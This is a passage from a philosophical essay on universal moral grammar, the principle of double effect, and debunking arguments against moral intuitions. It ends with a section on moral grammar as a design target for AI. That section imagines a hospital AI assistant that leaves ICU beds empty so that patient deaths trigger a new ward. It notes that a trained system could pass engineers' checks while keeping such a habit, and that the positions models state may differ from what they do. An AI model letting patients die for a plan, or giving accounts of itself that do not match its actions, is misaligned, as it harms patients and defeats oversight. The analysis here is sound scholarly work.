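Children who are learning subtraction provide a closer comparison. Some take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. They get 58 − 23 right, but for 52 − 17 they answer 45 instead of 35. Such a child may be calm, attentive and confident, have nothing to gain, and give the same answer next week. The rule "take the smaller digit from the larger" describes her competence exactly and explains both her correct and incorrect answers. Nobody would conclude that the rule is presumptively a good way to subtract. A principle that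 explains a set of judgments deserves only as much credit as the judgments do.

We know that the child is wrong because we can count out 52 beans and take away 17. Ethics has nothing that everyone recognizes as the equivalent of counting beans, and agreement among the judges is a poor substitute if universal moral grammar is true. Suppose that 101 people each have a 60% chance of judging an issue correctly, and that their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is then about 98%, which is why we would like a large and varied group of judges. But if they all judge by a single inborn system, and nothing else affects their verdicts, they will all agree, and the chance that the majority is right will still be 60%, the same as for a single judge.

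If we discover that a principle is innate and universal, we therefore lose one of the usual reasons for trusting it, because we should expect people to agree on it whether or not it is correct. For the same reason, Kamm's alarm on hearing that people in other cultures share her distinctions was reasonable.

A defender can answer that this proves too much. All human beings share a visual system, and we trust what we see. But we can check vision by touching things, measuring them and predicting what will happen. Basic logic is a better example, since nobody can check it without using it. In "How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?" (2008), the philosophers David Enoch and Joshua Schechter argue that we may rely on a basic method when it is our only hope of succeeding in a project we cannot rationally avoid. Deciding what to do is plausibly such a project, and it is hard to see how anybody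 could decide moral questions without relying on some moral judgments.

This supports the Default premise without requiring proof of reliability. However, it supports trust in moral judgment as a whole, not double effect in particular. Someone who stops distinguishing between means and side effects can still deliberate well, as Hare and Singer did. The presumption in favor of double effect must therefore be weak, and fairly ordinary reasons, such as a good argument that the distinction is pointless, should be enough to override it.

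### When two grammars differ

A Londoner would not say "the car needs washed." She and the speaker from Pennsylvania have different grammars, but they do not disagree about anything. Each can describe the other's dialect accurately, and neither has to change how they speak.

Suppose that Alice's moral grammar permits Ned to throw the switch and Bella's forbids it. Both descriptions are true, but if Ned asks Alice and Bella for advice, he cannot follow both answers. They also believe that they disagree and will offer each other reasons, so Bella is unlikely to be satisfied with learning that she has described her own grammar correctly.

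A moral grammarian should reply that a judgment produced by a grammar need not be about the grammar. The visual system produces the belief that there is a cat on the mat, and this belief is about the cat. In the same way, Bella's judgment is about Ned and the man on the track. This reply seems right, and it explains how two people with different grammars can disagree. But it also gives up the part of the comparison with language that would have given the principle authority. If Bella's judgment is about Ned, an accurate description of her grammar does not show that the judgment is true.

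Some philosophers would keep the comparison with grammar and give up the idea that communities with different moral principles disagree. Gilbert Harman, who was interested in the parallel between moral theory and linguistics, defended a relativism on which judgments of what someone ought to do make sense only relative to an agreement or framework. "Forbidden" would then be like "grammatical", which is always short for "grammatical in some language". Double effect would bind the people whose framework includes it, but they could not tell anyone outside the framework that he ought to follow it. Nor could critics of the slaveholding town say that its people ought to give up slavery, if the town's framework differed enough from theirs.

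Proponents of a universal grammar may hope to avoid the problem because, on their view, everyone has the same basic principles. In that case Alice and Bella must disagree about the facts, or one of them has made a performance error. But universality does not answer Singer, because if the grammar had developed differently in our species, everyone would agree on something else. A believer in Constitution would have to say that pushing the man would then be permissible. Someone who thinks the push is wrong because of what it does to the man has no reason to say so.

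### Acquisition, choice and Goodman's circle

In the account that Mikhail draws from Rawls, a descriptively adequate principle can gain further support in two ways. One is a theory of acquisition, which would show how the principle develops from human nature and normal experience. The other is a proof that rational people would choose the principle in suitable conditions, such as Rawls's original position. Together with the presumption, these form a threefold justification.

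The support from acquisition depends partly on an ambiguity in the word "justify". In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky counts both descriptive and explanatory adequacy as ways to justify a grammar. Both justify the linguist's theory as a true account of the speaker, but neither shows that the speaker's rules are good ones, and linguists do not ask whether they are. Similarly, an account of how children acquire the principle of double effect would give us more reason to believe that people have it.

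We would trust a moral principle less if we learned that it came from propaganda, so a good theory of how we acquire moral principles might support one a little by ruling that out. But people can have inborn tendencies that they would do better to resist. If a preference for members of one's own group turned out to be innate, we would not take this as an argument for it.

An argument from rational choice is of the right kind, because it gives people a reason to accept a principle. We can test its strength by setting aside the other two supports. Suppose that no one's moral grammar contained a certain principle, but that everyone would choose it after fair and informed reflection. Most contractualists would recommend that we adopt it, provided that people could learn to live by it. If instead everyone's grammar contained a principle that nobody would choose under those conditions, it would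 be hard to say why we should go on obeying it.

Double effect might not pass this test. The six workers who draw lots for their places would accept a rule that permits the push. People choosing rules for a whole society might decide differently. They might fear living where anybody may use their bodies for a good enough cause, or doubt that those who pushed would calculate correctly. These considerations favor a rule against pushing, but the reason is its effects on security and trust. It is much harder to find a reason for these people to treat Ned and Oscar differently.

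However, the choice argument is not entirely independent of the judgments it is supposed to support. Rawls tells us to describe the original position so that the principles chosen there match our considered judgments, after some adjustment on both sides. If the parties chose a principle that permitted slavery, he would conclude that we had described their situation badly. Our judgments therefore help determine which principles the parties choose.

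Nelson Goodman, to whom Mikhail traces reflective equilibrium, thought that a circle of this kind was harmless. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he wrote that we justify a rule of inference by showing that it agrees with the particular inferences we accept, and justify a particular inference by showing that it agrees with the rules. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. Goodman said that the only justification either needs lies in the agreement reached this way.

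Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected in 1980 that people's rules and inferences can agree even when the rules are bad. Many gamblers think that black is more likely after a run of reds, and they accept the general rule when somebody states it to them, but the rule is false. Rawls's ambitious form of reflective equilibrium partly answers this objection, since a gambler who had considered every relevant argument would have met the mathematics of probability. The answer works because the mathematics does not depend on his gambling habits.

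Even if we accept Goodman's model, it does not support the step from description to justification. The model requires people to consider a rule and decide whether to keep it. Double effect is supposed to be an operative principle that most people cannot state, so they have never made that decision. Proving that it is operative only identifies the rule. Someone would still have to show it to people, and some of them would change their judgments instead of endorsing it. Some people did so in Cushman, Young and Hauser's experiment when they had to justify distinguishing a means from a side effect.

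### The 2013 symposium

The relation between description and justification was also a topic of the 2013 symposium on Mikhail's book, with comments by Zimmerman, by Enoch, and jointly by Chemla, Egré and Schlenker. Enoch's comment was titled "On Analogies, Disanalogies, and Moral Philosophy". In announcing his reply, Mikhail lists as separate topics whether double effect is descriptively adequate, whether Rawls was a moral psychologist, and how descriptive ethics and normative ethics are related to each other and to metaethics, which concerns what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

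Enoch's metaethics leaves less room than most for an appeal to grammar. On his university page, *Prof. David Enoch*, he defends a realism on which there are moral facts that "we discover rather than create or construct". These facts do not depend on us and cannot be reduced to ordinary natural facts. The facts of English grammar do depend on English speakers, so on this view the comparison between morality and grammar fails where Hare thought it did. An accurate moral grammar could at most be evidence of the moral facts, and only if we had reason to think our judgments track them. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who also thought that rightness was irreducible, was willing to use such evidence. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he took the convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics, much as perceptions are the data of science. A realist can therefore use descriptive work, but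 only with the Reliability premise.

Rawls's argument gives a principle the presumption only because the principle explains people's considered judgments. Zimmerman's experiment raises doubts about this earlier step, since just as many people permitted Ned's act as Oscar's. If people do not distinguish the two acts, double effect has no distinction to explain, and Rawls's argument does not apply to it.

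Mikhail himself is more sympathetic to naturalism, the view that morality is part of the natural world. In the same announcement, he discusses a book by the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who, like Hume and Darwin, traces morality to a moral sense that nature has made universal in the species. He objects to her reliance on genetics and neuroscience, and thinks researchers should first learn how the mind processes moral information. But he describes Hume's and Darwin's idea as a central insight to carry forward.

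For a follower of Hume, moral grammar can matter more than it does for Enoch. Mahlmann begins his chapter with Hume's remark that a man who calls someone vicious must appeal to "some universal principle of the human frame". If moral claims by their nature appeal to a response that all human beings share, we can learn a great deal about which claims succeed from a theory of that response. But Hume also wanted the judge to set aside his private situation and take up a general point of view. The relevant response is the one corrected in this way, and a psychologist who describes only the uncorrected response has not yet described what Hume thought moral language was about.

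### Human rights

The final chapter of Mikhail's *Elements of Moral Cognition* opens with epigraphs that include Article 1 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which states that human beings are born free and equal and are "endowed with reason and conscience". Mikhail has since suggested that a shared, intuitive sense of justice might support a system of universal human rights. If so, a description of the moral faculty would have a large practical consequence, because it would answer the charge that such rights are merely Western customs.

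Carchidi argues that if the moral faculty is finite and innate, it allows only a limited range of moral systems. People who grew up under different systems can therefore converge when they reason together, and in doing so come closer to the principles they shared from the start. He thinks this happened when the Declaration was drafted. The commission's 18 members came from a wide variety of nations. The UN staff studied the world's constitutions and rights documents and prepared more than 400 pages of commentary. Carchidi cites a historian who found remarkably little disagreement about the substance and said the biggest battles were political.

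The drafters also left the philosophical foundations aside. Jacques Maritain, a French philosopher who took part in a related UNESCO inquiry, reported that people of opposed ideologies agreed on a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why. This resembles the trolley experiments, in which people agree about cases but give different reasons or none. But diplomats also leave out reasons when negotiating, because a vague text is easier to sign. The vote was 48 in favor and none against, with eight abstentions, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, each of which had its own objections. Two world wars would have given governments a motive to agree even without shared inborn principles.

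Carchidi himself holds that the intuitions are innate but human rights norms are not, and that moral grammar alone cannot explain why the Declaration was adopted. To fill the gap, he borrows the philosopher William Talbott's account of moral discovery, in which people gradually learn from particular injustices, often because the victims protest. This is sensible, but it shifts much of the explanation to history. The same moral faculty was presumably present during thousands of years of slavery, so it cannot by itself explain why people came to condemn slavery.

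The Declaration is also much broader in scope than the model. Mikhail's four rules cover battery, homicide and rescue. They might bear on the ban on torture, since torture uses pain as a means, but they have no connection to Article 24, which includes periodic holidays with pay.

Mahlmann tries to close some of this distance by deriving equal rights from a principle of justice that he finds in people's considered judgments. In his view, a just distribution gives each person a share in proportion to some relevant criterion. For fundamental rights, the only reasonable criterion is being human. Everyone is equally human, so everyone should have equal rights. Mahlmann points out that the great political struggles were mostly about the criterion and who satisfied it, rather than about whether to treat equals equally. In some the disputed criterion was noble birth, and in others men denied that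 women were fully human.

Mahlmann's history shows the limits of description, because if aristocrats and democrats shared the principle that equals deserve equal treatment, that principle cannot decide between them. The choice depends on the premise that humanity is the only reasonable criterion for equality. That premise is very plausible, but Mahlmann has to defend it as a moral claim, and defenders of aristocracy had the same cognitive faculty and rejected it. He also requires considered judgments to be dispassionate and free from factual errors, to separate them from those of, in his example, a misogynist racist. This requirement will exclude many racist judgments, since they usually rest on false beliefs, but imposing it involves some moral choices before the description begins.

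A shared moral faculty may support human rights in a more modest way. It would show that people everywhere can understand the reasons for these rights, and that no culture is by nature closed to those reasons. This is worth knowing because governments sometimes deny it. But the faculty doesn't establish which rights people have, and rights can't depend on possessing it, since newborns and people with severe brain damage have rights too.

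### A doctor and a legislator

Suppose, finally, that researchers prove that the principle of double effect operates in everyone's moral judgment. A doctor has a patient who is dying in severe pain and asks her to end the pain. She could give him a dose of painkillers that she expects to relieve it but that may also shorten his life. Or she could give him an injection that ends the pain by killing him. Because he consents, neither act is battery, but his consent does not remove the homicide. Death is a side effect of the painkillers but the means of relief in the injection, so the principle permits the first act and forbids the second.

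If Hare and Singer are right, the doctor can learn from the proof how her colleagues and the patient's family are likely to react, and perhaps why she feels reluctant herself, but it gives her no reason to think that the injection is wrong. Hare would have her ask what she could prescribe for everyone in such a situation, including herself as the patient. If the patient would rather die now, the doctor may well decide to give the injection.

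On Rawls's presumption, she may start by trusting her reluctance, even if she cannot explain it, and may act on the principle without first proving it. But the patient can give her reasons against it, for example that the two acts have the same result for him and that he is the only person they harm. She then has to weigh his reasons, and she cannot answer them by saying that everybody's mind works like hers. If she also accepts Enoch's realism, she has to ask whether evolution or upbringing would have made her judgments sensitive to moral facts.

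Contractualists would have her ask what rule patients and doctors could all accept. The patients and doctors might forbid the injection because they fear that doctors would pressure patients or make mistakes, or they might allow it with safeguards. Either way, they would need to know what is in people's moral grammar only to predict which rules doctors will manage to follow.

Unlike the doctor, a legislator has reason to favor a principle because people already judge by it. Citizens understand and obey a law more easily if it fits their existing judgments, and juries are more willing to enforce it. In *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), the US Supreme Court relied partly on the difference between intended and foreseen death when it upheld New York's ban on assisted suicide, although doctors there could lawfully give pain relief that might hasten death. If double effect is operative in everyone, such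 a law should seem natural to most people. That is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the law is justified, since laws that discriminated against women also once seemed natural.

The legislator's position also differs because she chooses a policy for thousands of patients and can estimate how many will die earlier, and how many will suffer longer, under each version of the law. In "Intending, Foreseeing, and the State" (2007), Enoch argued that even if the distinction between intending and foreseeing harm matters in private life, we have especially strong reasons to deny that it has moral significance in itself when the state acts. If he is right, a legislator could know that the principle of double effect is innate in her and all her constituents, and she would still have to justify the ban by its consequences for patients or by their rights.

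## Whether the origin of the intuitions discredits them

In 1974, Peter Singer argued that a description of people's moral judgments cannot justify a principle. By 2005 he thought that a good description could also undermine one. Psychologists might discover that people condemn Ian and excuse Hank because of something nobody would accept as a reason, and that would weaken the principles philosophers have fitted to these cases.

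### Singer's argument and Greene's

In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) notes that for most of the time in which human moral feelings evolved, people lived in small groups and could attack one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, or with a stick or a stone. He thinks that the emotional response in Greene's theory evolved to deal with such violence, and that throwing a switch does not provoke it because our ancestors never met anything like a switch. Singer sees no moral significance in whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or became possible only two hundred years ago.

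He does not claim that evolution shows us what is right. When a Manchester newspaper suggested that Darwin had proved that might is right, Darwin called it "rather a good squib", and Singer thinks that anyone who reads a moral direction into evolution makes the mistake that the newspaper was joking about. His own argument is negative:

1. People judge the push and the switch differently because only the push is close-up violence of the kind our ancestors knew.
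2. Whether a killing has that feature does not matter morally.
3. Therefore, the difference between people's judgments is not evidence of a moral difference between the acts.

Singer concludes that "there is no point in trying to find moral principles" that justify the differing verdicts. If he is right, the principles Kamm has spent years working out are only a very exact description of an evolved emotional reaction.

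Joshua Greene gives an argument of the same form in "The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul" (2008), but he has changed his mind about which feature triggers the alarm. In 2001 he and his colleagues proposed that the alarm responds when the agent causes serious bodily harm to a particular person without merely redirecting an existing threat. Kamm had already published a case that does not fit this proposal. A trolley is heading toward five people seated on a giant lazy Susan. The agent can push the turntable to swing them to safety, but it will then ram and kill a bystander. Pushing it creates a new threat that kills a particular person, yet Kamm thinks the agent may push. Greene conceded that the proposal did not work, and by 2009 he had replaced it with personal force.

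He still concludes that deontological judgments, which treat some acts as wrong even when they would have the best results, respond to morally irrelevant features and so are unlikely to be true. He also suspects that deontological philosophers, including Kant, invent theories to defend what their emotions would have made them believe anyway. Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, finds little or no evidence for this suspicion.

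Singer also thought that Greene's experiments showed which judgments to keep. The minority who approved of acts like the push had taken longer to answer, as if they had reasoned their way past an emotional reaction, and Singer considered their answer the rational one. But Greene's team had compared the average time of all approving answers with that of all disapproving ones, across different stories. Berker (2009) explains in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* that some of these stories were hardly dilemmas. In one, a man considers having his wife raped so that she will appreciate him when he comforts her. Nearly everyone quickly said no to such stories, which lowered the average time for disapproval. When Greene's team left them out, there was no longer a reliable difference.

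Kahane adds that people who approve of the push usually say only that it is permissible, whereas a utilitarian would say it is required. If approval depended on effortful reasoning, a distracting task should have made it less common, but the task only slowed the approving answers. So there is little evidence that thinking harder makes people utilitarians. This weakens Singer's positive view, but the three-step argument does not depend on that view.

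### How reactions become principles

In *The Philosopher in the Theater*, Cushman and Greene address intricate principles more directly. They try to explain why the principles of philosophers and lawyers are often complex and peculiar, and why people hold on to them anyway. On their view, philosophers do carefully what everybody does, which is to react to particular cases and then look for a general rule that fits their reactions.

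Suppose that, as in Cushman and Young's derived model, a person's reactions follow a simple rule against intentionally causing harm, but the rule uses unconscious ideas of cause and intention that she cannot put into words. When she writes the rule down, she has to use the ideas she can state. These do not quite match the unconscious ones, so her rule gives the wrong verdict on some case, and she adds a clause to fix it. The revised rule fails on another case, and she adds a second clause. She ends up with a principle that is, in Cushman and Greene's words, "complicated, insufficient, and sometimes alarmingly un-moral".

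"Universal Moral Grammar and the Defense of Intricate Moral Principles" uses causation in law as an example. In one simple legal sense, an act causes an event if the event would not have happened without it. Suppose Frank wins a shooting contest, and Bruce, who needed the prize money, cancels his trip home for Thanksgiving. His aunt Mary chokes on a cranberry and dies, although Bruce, who knows CPR, would have saved her. Mary would be alive if Frank had not fired, but nobody blames him. Lawyers therefore also use "proximate cause", which depends partly on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm. This concept fits people's reactions much better, but nobody has managed to define it, and foresight does not seem to belong in a theory of causation.

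People do give up some natural theories. Many start with ideas about motion that resemble physics before Newton, and they can correct these by watching how objects move. Cushman and Greene argue that we can check a moral principle only against our own reactions, which persist however odd the principle looks.

A defender of moral grammar can say that a principle is intricate because the mind it describes is intricate. Cushman and Greene agree, but their explanation would hold even if the principle had no moral point. If they are right, then when a principle fits Kamm's judgments but seems pointless, she should take more seriously the possibility that it is pointless.

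But a peculiar principle is not always mistaken. In Frank's case, the simple theory was wrong and the reaction that lawyers could not define was right. A court that applied only the simple theory would have to treat Frank as a cause of Mary's death. Cushman and Greene also admit that their account does not cover every complicated rule. American courts sometimes exclude reliable evidence because the police obtained it improperly. This rule offends Cushman and Greene's own intuitions about particular trials, and they think it survives because it restrains the police. Someone might defend double effect in the same way, whatever its origin, by showing that we are safer if everyone observes it.

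### Whether the science does any work

Berker first rejects three shortcuts that make the argument seem stronger than it is. We cannot dismiss deontological judgments just because emotions produce them, since many philosophers think that emotions help us see what matters. Nor can we dismiss them as hasty rules of thumb, because we must already know the right answers to know that a rule of thumb goes wrong. And if an evolutionary history were enough to discredit a judgment, it would also discredit consequentialist and mathematical judgments.

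Without the shortcuts, the argument depends on its second premise, that the feature people respond to does not matter, which is a moral judgment people make by reflection. Berker points out that we could then delete every reference to emotion, evolution and the brain without weakening the argument. A deontologist can also use the same form of argument to say that consequentialist judgments are unreliable because they ignore something that does matter, such as the fact that the person who dies to save the five gets nothing in return. We are then back to the old dispute between consequentialism and deontology.

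Singer and Greene both accept that they need a moral premise, and Singer writes that Greene's data alone cannot prove any view about right and wrong. They disagree with Berker, who thinks the science adds little. Berker seems right about brain scans and prehistory. If muscular force is morally irrelevant, it does not matter whether people acquired their reaction to it in prehistory or recently.

However, the first premise is still a psychological claim, and reflection is a poor way to test it because most people cannot say what produces their verdicts on means and side effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that science can show which factors influence our judgments but not which factors distort them. We may easily agree that a factor is irrelevant and still need an experiment to learn that it influences us.

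Berker allows science a smaller role. He compares it to a friend who suggests that you try a certain theorem in a proof. If the proof works, you no longer need your friend's word. The comparison fits brain scans better than experiments on verdicts. You can check a proof by thinking it through, but a philosopher who suspects that her verdict on Footbridge depends on muscular force cannot confirm this by thinking more. Someone has to vary the force and see whether the verdict changes.

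### How far the doubt spreads

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, asks what else such arguments would discredit. By the same reasoning, if you learn that you hold a belief only because you flipped a coin, you should stop relying on it, because the result of a coin flip doesn't depend on whether the belief is true. The belief may still be true, and you may find good reasons for it later. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, a critic would still have to address Marx's reasons for them.

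A principle with independent support is therefore fairly safe from the argument, which most threatens principles that rest only on verdicts about cases, as many intricate principles do. Support from a more general theory may not help, because philosophers may have shaped the theory to fit the same verdicts.

If Mikhail's theory of universal moral grammar were true, it would help the debunker by supplying the claim that a moral disposition is innate. Kahane suggests that the simplest debunking argument would show only this, and then add that nothing likely to have made the disposition innate was tracking moral truth. It would not matter which evolutionary story was correct. If the disposition was an accidental by-product, that would discredit it further, since an accident is even closer to chance. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, argues that the empirical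 details do matter to the broader case against objective moral facts.

Kahane sees two difficulties with these arguments. First, they seem to assume a moral truth independent of our attitudes, which our judgments could miss. This assumption is awkward for Greene, because if moral principles reflect only reactions in our own minds, as he and Cushman suggest, those reactions have no independent truth to get wrong. A follower of Hume could accept all of the psychology and keep any distinction that still seems important to her after reflection.

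The second difficulty is that the doubt is hard to limit to some moral judgments. Singer exempts the judgment that five deaths are worse than one. He argues that evolution selects for concern for relatives and for those who return favors, so it cannot explain impartial concern for strangers, which must be a "rational intuition". Kahane replies that impartial concern is an extension of the partial kind. He imagines a man who is driven to count the blades of grass in his own yard. Someone may tell him that his yard is not special, but if counting grass is pointless, counting all the grass in the world is no better. Likewise, if evolution discredits our concern for a few people, extending that concern to everybody does not restore its credibility. Evolution can explain the belief that pain is bad at least as easily. Kahane suspects that if any moral view survived, it would be "more Nietzsche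 than Singer".

A debunker need not first describe a faculty that does find moral truth, and Kahane does not demand it. We know that coin tosses are no guide to the truth without having a theory of what is a reliable guide. But Singer proposes to discard some judgments and keep others, so he needs to say what makes the ones he keeps more reliable. He calls this a large and difficult task, and admits that it is not easy even to specify what it would mean for a moral judgment to have a rational basis.

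Defenders of common moral judgments may also deny that evolution and upbringing fully explain those judgments. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares morality with mathematics, where an explanation of a competent person's beliefs would be misleading if it left out her grasp of the reasons for them. If people sometimes believe that an act is wrong because they recognize why it is wrong, an account that mentions only those two causes leaves out the most important part. This reply is easiest to accept for beliefs that people can defend, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong. Extending it to double effect requires supposing that people recognize a reason that most of them cannot state.

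### The push and the trapdoor

Suppose that Clara condemns Ian for pushing the large man off the bridge but thinks it permissible for Victor to drop him through a trapdoor by throwing a switch. Both agents use the man as a means, and in both cases one person dies and five live. If Clara's verdicts differ because Ian touches his victim or uses his muscles on him, the debunking argument is about as strong as it ever gets. Berker himself grants that it makes no moral difference whether one harms somebody with bare hands or from a distance. Some participants in Cushman, Young and Hauser's experiment also rejected physical contact as a reason.

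Clara should therefore stop treating the two acts differently, but the argument does not show whether she is wrong to object to the push or wrong to accept the trapdoor. Singer would have her approve of both acts, while a defender of double effect would have her condemn both, on the grounds that the trapdoor makes a killing seem less wrong than it is.

Greene reasons in the second way about charity. In a passage that Kahane quotes, he supposes that we ignore starving children far away only because our ancestors never dealt with distant people. He suspects that our lack of feeling for the distant child is the mistake, and does not infer that we may also ignore a child nearby. Someone who reasons this way about the bridge will conclude that Victor has done something terrible.

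Clara's reaction to the push may also be a fair guide to whether we should praise it rather than to whether it is right. Singer, following Henry Sidgwick, separates these two questions. We might not want to praise anyone capable of pushing a stranger off a bridge, because he may do it again when it saves nobody.

Contact may instead work as in Feltz and May's comparison with color vision, only helping Clara notice that Ian is using the man. In that case, she doesn't object to touching as such. She has failed to notice that Victor uses his victim too, and she should correct her verdict on him. So the correction her two verdicts need can depend on which psychological theory is true.

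### The same switch, with and without the victim

Singer's evolutionary story doesn't explain why some people distinguish Ned from Oscar. Both men throw a railway switch, so their actions would have been equally unfamiliar to our ancestors. The cases differ in whether the agent's plan depends on the man being on the track. Singer discusses a similar case, Loop, but he uses it to show that most people do not follow the rule against using a person as a means. That is evidence against double effect as a description of how most people judge, but it does not show that those who do follow the rule are responding to something irrelevant.

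These intuitive judgments also depend on working out the agent's plan, so they are unlike a blind alarm. Kahane notes that deontological responses appear to involve attributions of intention and cause that are more complex than adding up costs and benefits. He adds that a fast, unconscious judgment need not be emotional, since judgments about grammar are automatic and seem to involve no emotion. Singer contrasts emotional reactions with judgments that have a rational basis, but Montemayor, in *Moral Innatism and Legal Theory*, calls this contrast "orthogonal" to universal moral grammar. People construct act trees without conscious reasoning, and doing so is not an emotional reaction.

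The computation also correctly detects that Ned's plan needs the man and Oscar's does not. Many people think this difference matters morally. Kantians say we must not treat a person merely as a means, and criminal courts often punish intended harm more severely than harm the offender only foresaw.

Others think an agent's intentions matter to our opinion of him but not to what he may do. Thomson asked whether a pilot who wonders if he may drop his bombs should really decide by examining his own intentions. A debunker needs an argument of that kind to discredit the distinction between Ned and Oscar, and whether such an argument succeeds does not depend on what psychologists find.

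Greene's later theory, that people respond mainly to a combination of force and intention, falls between the two cases. In the ratings that he and his colleagues reanalyzed, personal force more than doubled the effect of harming someone as a means. Someone who thinks force is irrelevant can reasonably discount the increase, but that gives her no reason to discount the effect that remains without force.

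Waldmann's theory may be the most useful to a debunker. If people condemn the push because they attend to the man the agent moves and give too little weight to the five, even a deontologist should want to correct for that, since she also thinks five deaths matter more than one. But after giving the five their full weight, she may still object more to moving a person into danger than to moving a danger toward a person, and Waldmann's experiments could not show whether she was wrong to do so.

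## Moral grammar as a design target for AI

A hospital or a car company that lets a machine make decisions wants people to find those decisions morally acceptable. Mikhail's model may look ready for this job, because its definitions and rules are exact enough for a program to apply to an act tree. Engineers could use a moral grammar in three ways:

- As rules, by having the system check each action it might take and reject the forbidden ones.
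- As a predictor of how people will judge an action, while somebody else decides what to do about it.
- As a source of test cases, by giving the system matched stories like Ned's and Oscar's and seeing which differences change its answers.

The three uses require different things of the theory. A rule for a machine has to be a good rule, so it isn't enough that people judge by it. To predict people's judgments, the theory only has to be accurate. It can supply useful test cases even if it is inaccurate, because two stories that differ in one respect can show that a system responds to that difference, whether or not people do.

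### A hospital with too few beds

Suppose an AI assistant assigns a hospital's intensive care beds. On Monday night two beds are free, and two patients will die without them. The assistant leaves the beds empty, and the patients die. The story could continue in two ways.

In Storm, the assistant expects six injured people on Tuesday. Each will need a bed for a few hours, and all six will die if Monday's patients still occupy the beds. In Quota, no storm is coming. The health ministry opens an emergency ward at any hospital whose weekly deaths pass a certain number. The two deaths take the hospital past that number, and the new ward saves six people.

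Double effect permits Storm and forbids Quota, although two people die and six live in both. In Storm the assistant needs the beds, and its plan would work just as well if the two patients recovered without them, whereas in Quota its plan requires the deaths. This is a point in favor of using double effect as a rule, because an assistant that only tries to reduce the number of deaths has no reason to avoid Quota. Most hospital managers would be horrified to learn that it let patients die to get a new ward.

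Mikhail's four rules do not give this result. The ban on battery does not apply, because the assistant has only left two beds empty, and the rescue principle does not settle cases where saving two people results in six other deaths. A machine that allocates beds harms people mostly by withholding beds, so its designers would need a further rule about omissions that serve a plan. The trolley experiments offer little evidence for such a rule.

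Now suppose that the beds are full. One patient needs his bed for another week and will die if moved to an ordinary ward. If the assistant orders staff to move him there, three other patients can use the bed for two days each and live. A version of double effect that forbids only intending death permits the transfer, because the man's death is a side effect of freeing the bed. Mikhail's version forbids the transfer, because lifting the man out of bed against his will is a battery and a necessary part of the plan. The designers would have to choose between the two versions before the assistant could start work.

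Most allocation decisions raise neither problem. If two patients need the same bed, double effect permits giving it to either, but it doesn't help in choosing between the younger patient, the sicker one and the one who came first. Many people also care whether a patient's own habits caused the illness. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) traces how people and language models reason from a patient's behavior to the cause of the disease, and from there to a decision about care. Mikhail's model covers none of these steps.

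### Finding out what the plan was

To apply double effect to Storm and Quota, someone has to know why the assistant left the beds empty. When an agent's reasons are unknown, Mikhail's listener presumes that the agent is a person of good will. Engineers can't presume this about the assistant, because they are running the check to find out whether they can trust it.

If the assistant works by searching through possible sequences of events, engineers can look at the sequence it chose. They can also rerun the same night with one change, which nobody can do with Ian on his bridge. In the rerun, the ministry ignores the number of deaths. If the assistant now admits the two patients, it was relying on their deaths in the first run.

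This test is less reliable for a system that learned by trial and error. Suppose that training rewarded the assistant for few deaths over the year, and that leaving beds empty late in the week often led to a new ward. The trained assistant may leave beds empty on Sundays without representing the ministry. It would do the same in the simulation and pass the test, even though it has the habit only because earlier deaths led to new wards. It isn't clear whether such an assistant intends anything. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, warn that human-centered legal concepts such as intent do not necessarily suit AI systems.

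Engineers could avoid the problem by borrowing tort law's wider notion of intention. They would then need to find out only which results the system was substantially certain would occur, which is easier. But the assistant was certain of the two deaths in Storm as well, so the wider notion would erase the distinction that double effect is meant to draw.

Asking the assistant for its reasons isn't a reliable alternative. People usually can't state the principle behind their verdicts on Ned and Oscar, and studies cited in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* have found that the moral positions language models state can differ from the decisions they make.

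### Whether people judge machines as they judge one another

Mikhail's experiments concerned human agents. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people apply the same norms to robots, in two online experiments with 316 people. In the story, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will crash into a wall. Either a repairman or a repair robot can switch it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. In the second experiment, 49% thought it wrong for the repairman to divert the train, but only 13% thought it wrong for the robot. When the train was not diverted, 15% condemned the repairman and 30% the robot.

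In that story the miner's death was supposed to be a side effect. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle rewrote it so that the train slows down because it hits him, and put the new version to 199 people. This time 36% condemned diverting the train and 16% condemned doing nothing, and it made no difference whether the agent was a man or a robot. Scheutz and Malle are cautious about concluding that people excuse robots more readily for side effects but hold everyone to the same standard about means. Their first story was ambiguous, and some readers may have thought that the repairman was using the miner and the robot was not. The new story also spoke of miners who "can be saved", which the old one did not.

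Later studies disagree even about the direction of the difference. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes an experiment in which people judged an AI system's action in a trolley case to be less permissible and more blameworthy than a human's, but made no such distinction in a footbridge case. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites more than 80 randomized experiments suggesting that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If so, double effect, which depends on intention, is a poor choice for a machine that should behave as people expect machines to. People may also object to a machine deciding at all. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments in which 5,837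 participants accepted euthanasia decisions less when a robot or AI system made them than when a doctor did.

A robot in a story usually has no history, but real machines have makers. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, told 1,002 American adults the story of the runaway mine train and varied whom they asked about:

| Whom the question concerned | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
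|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that company engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

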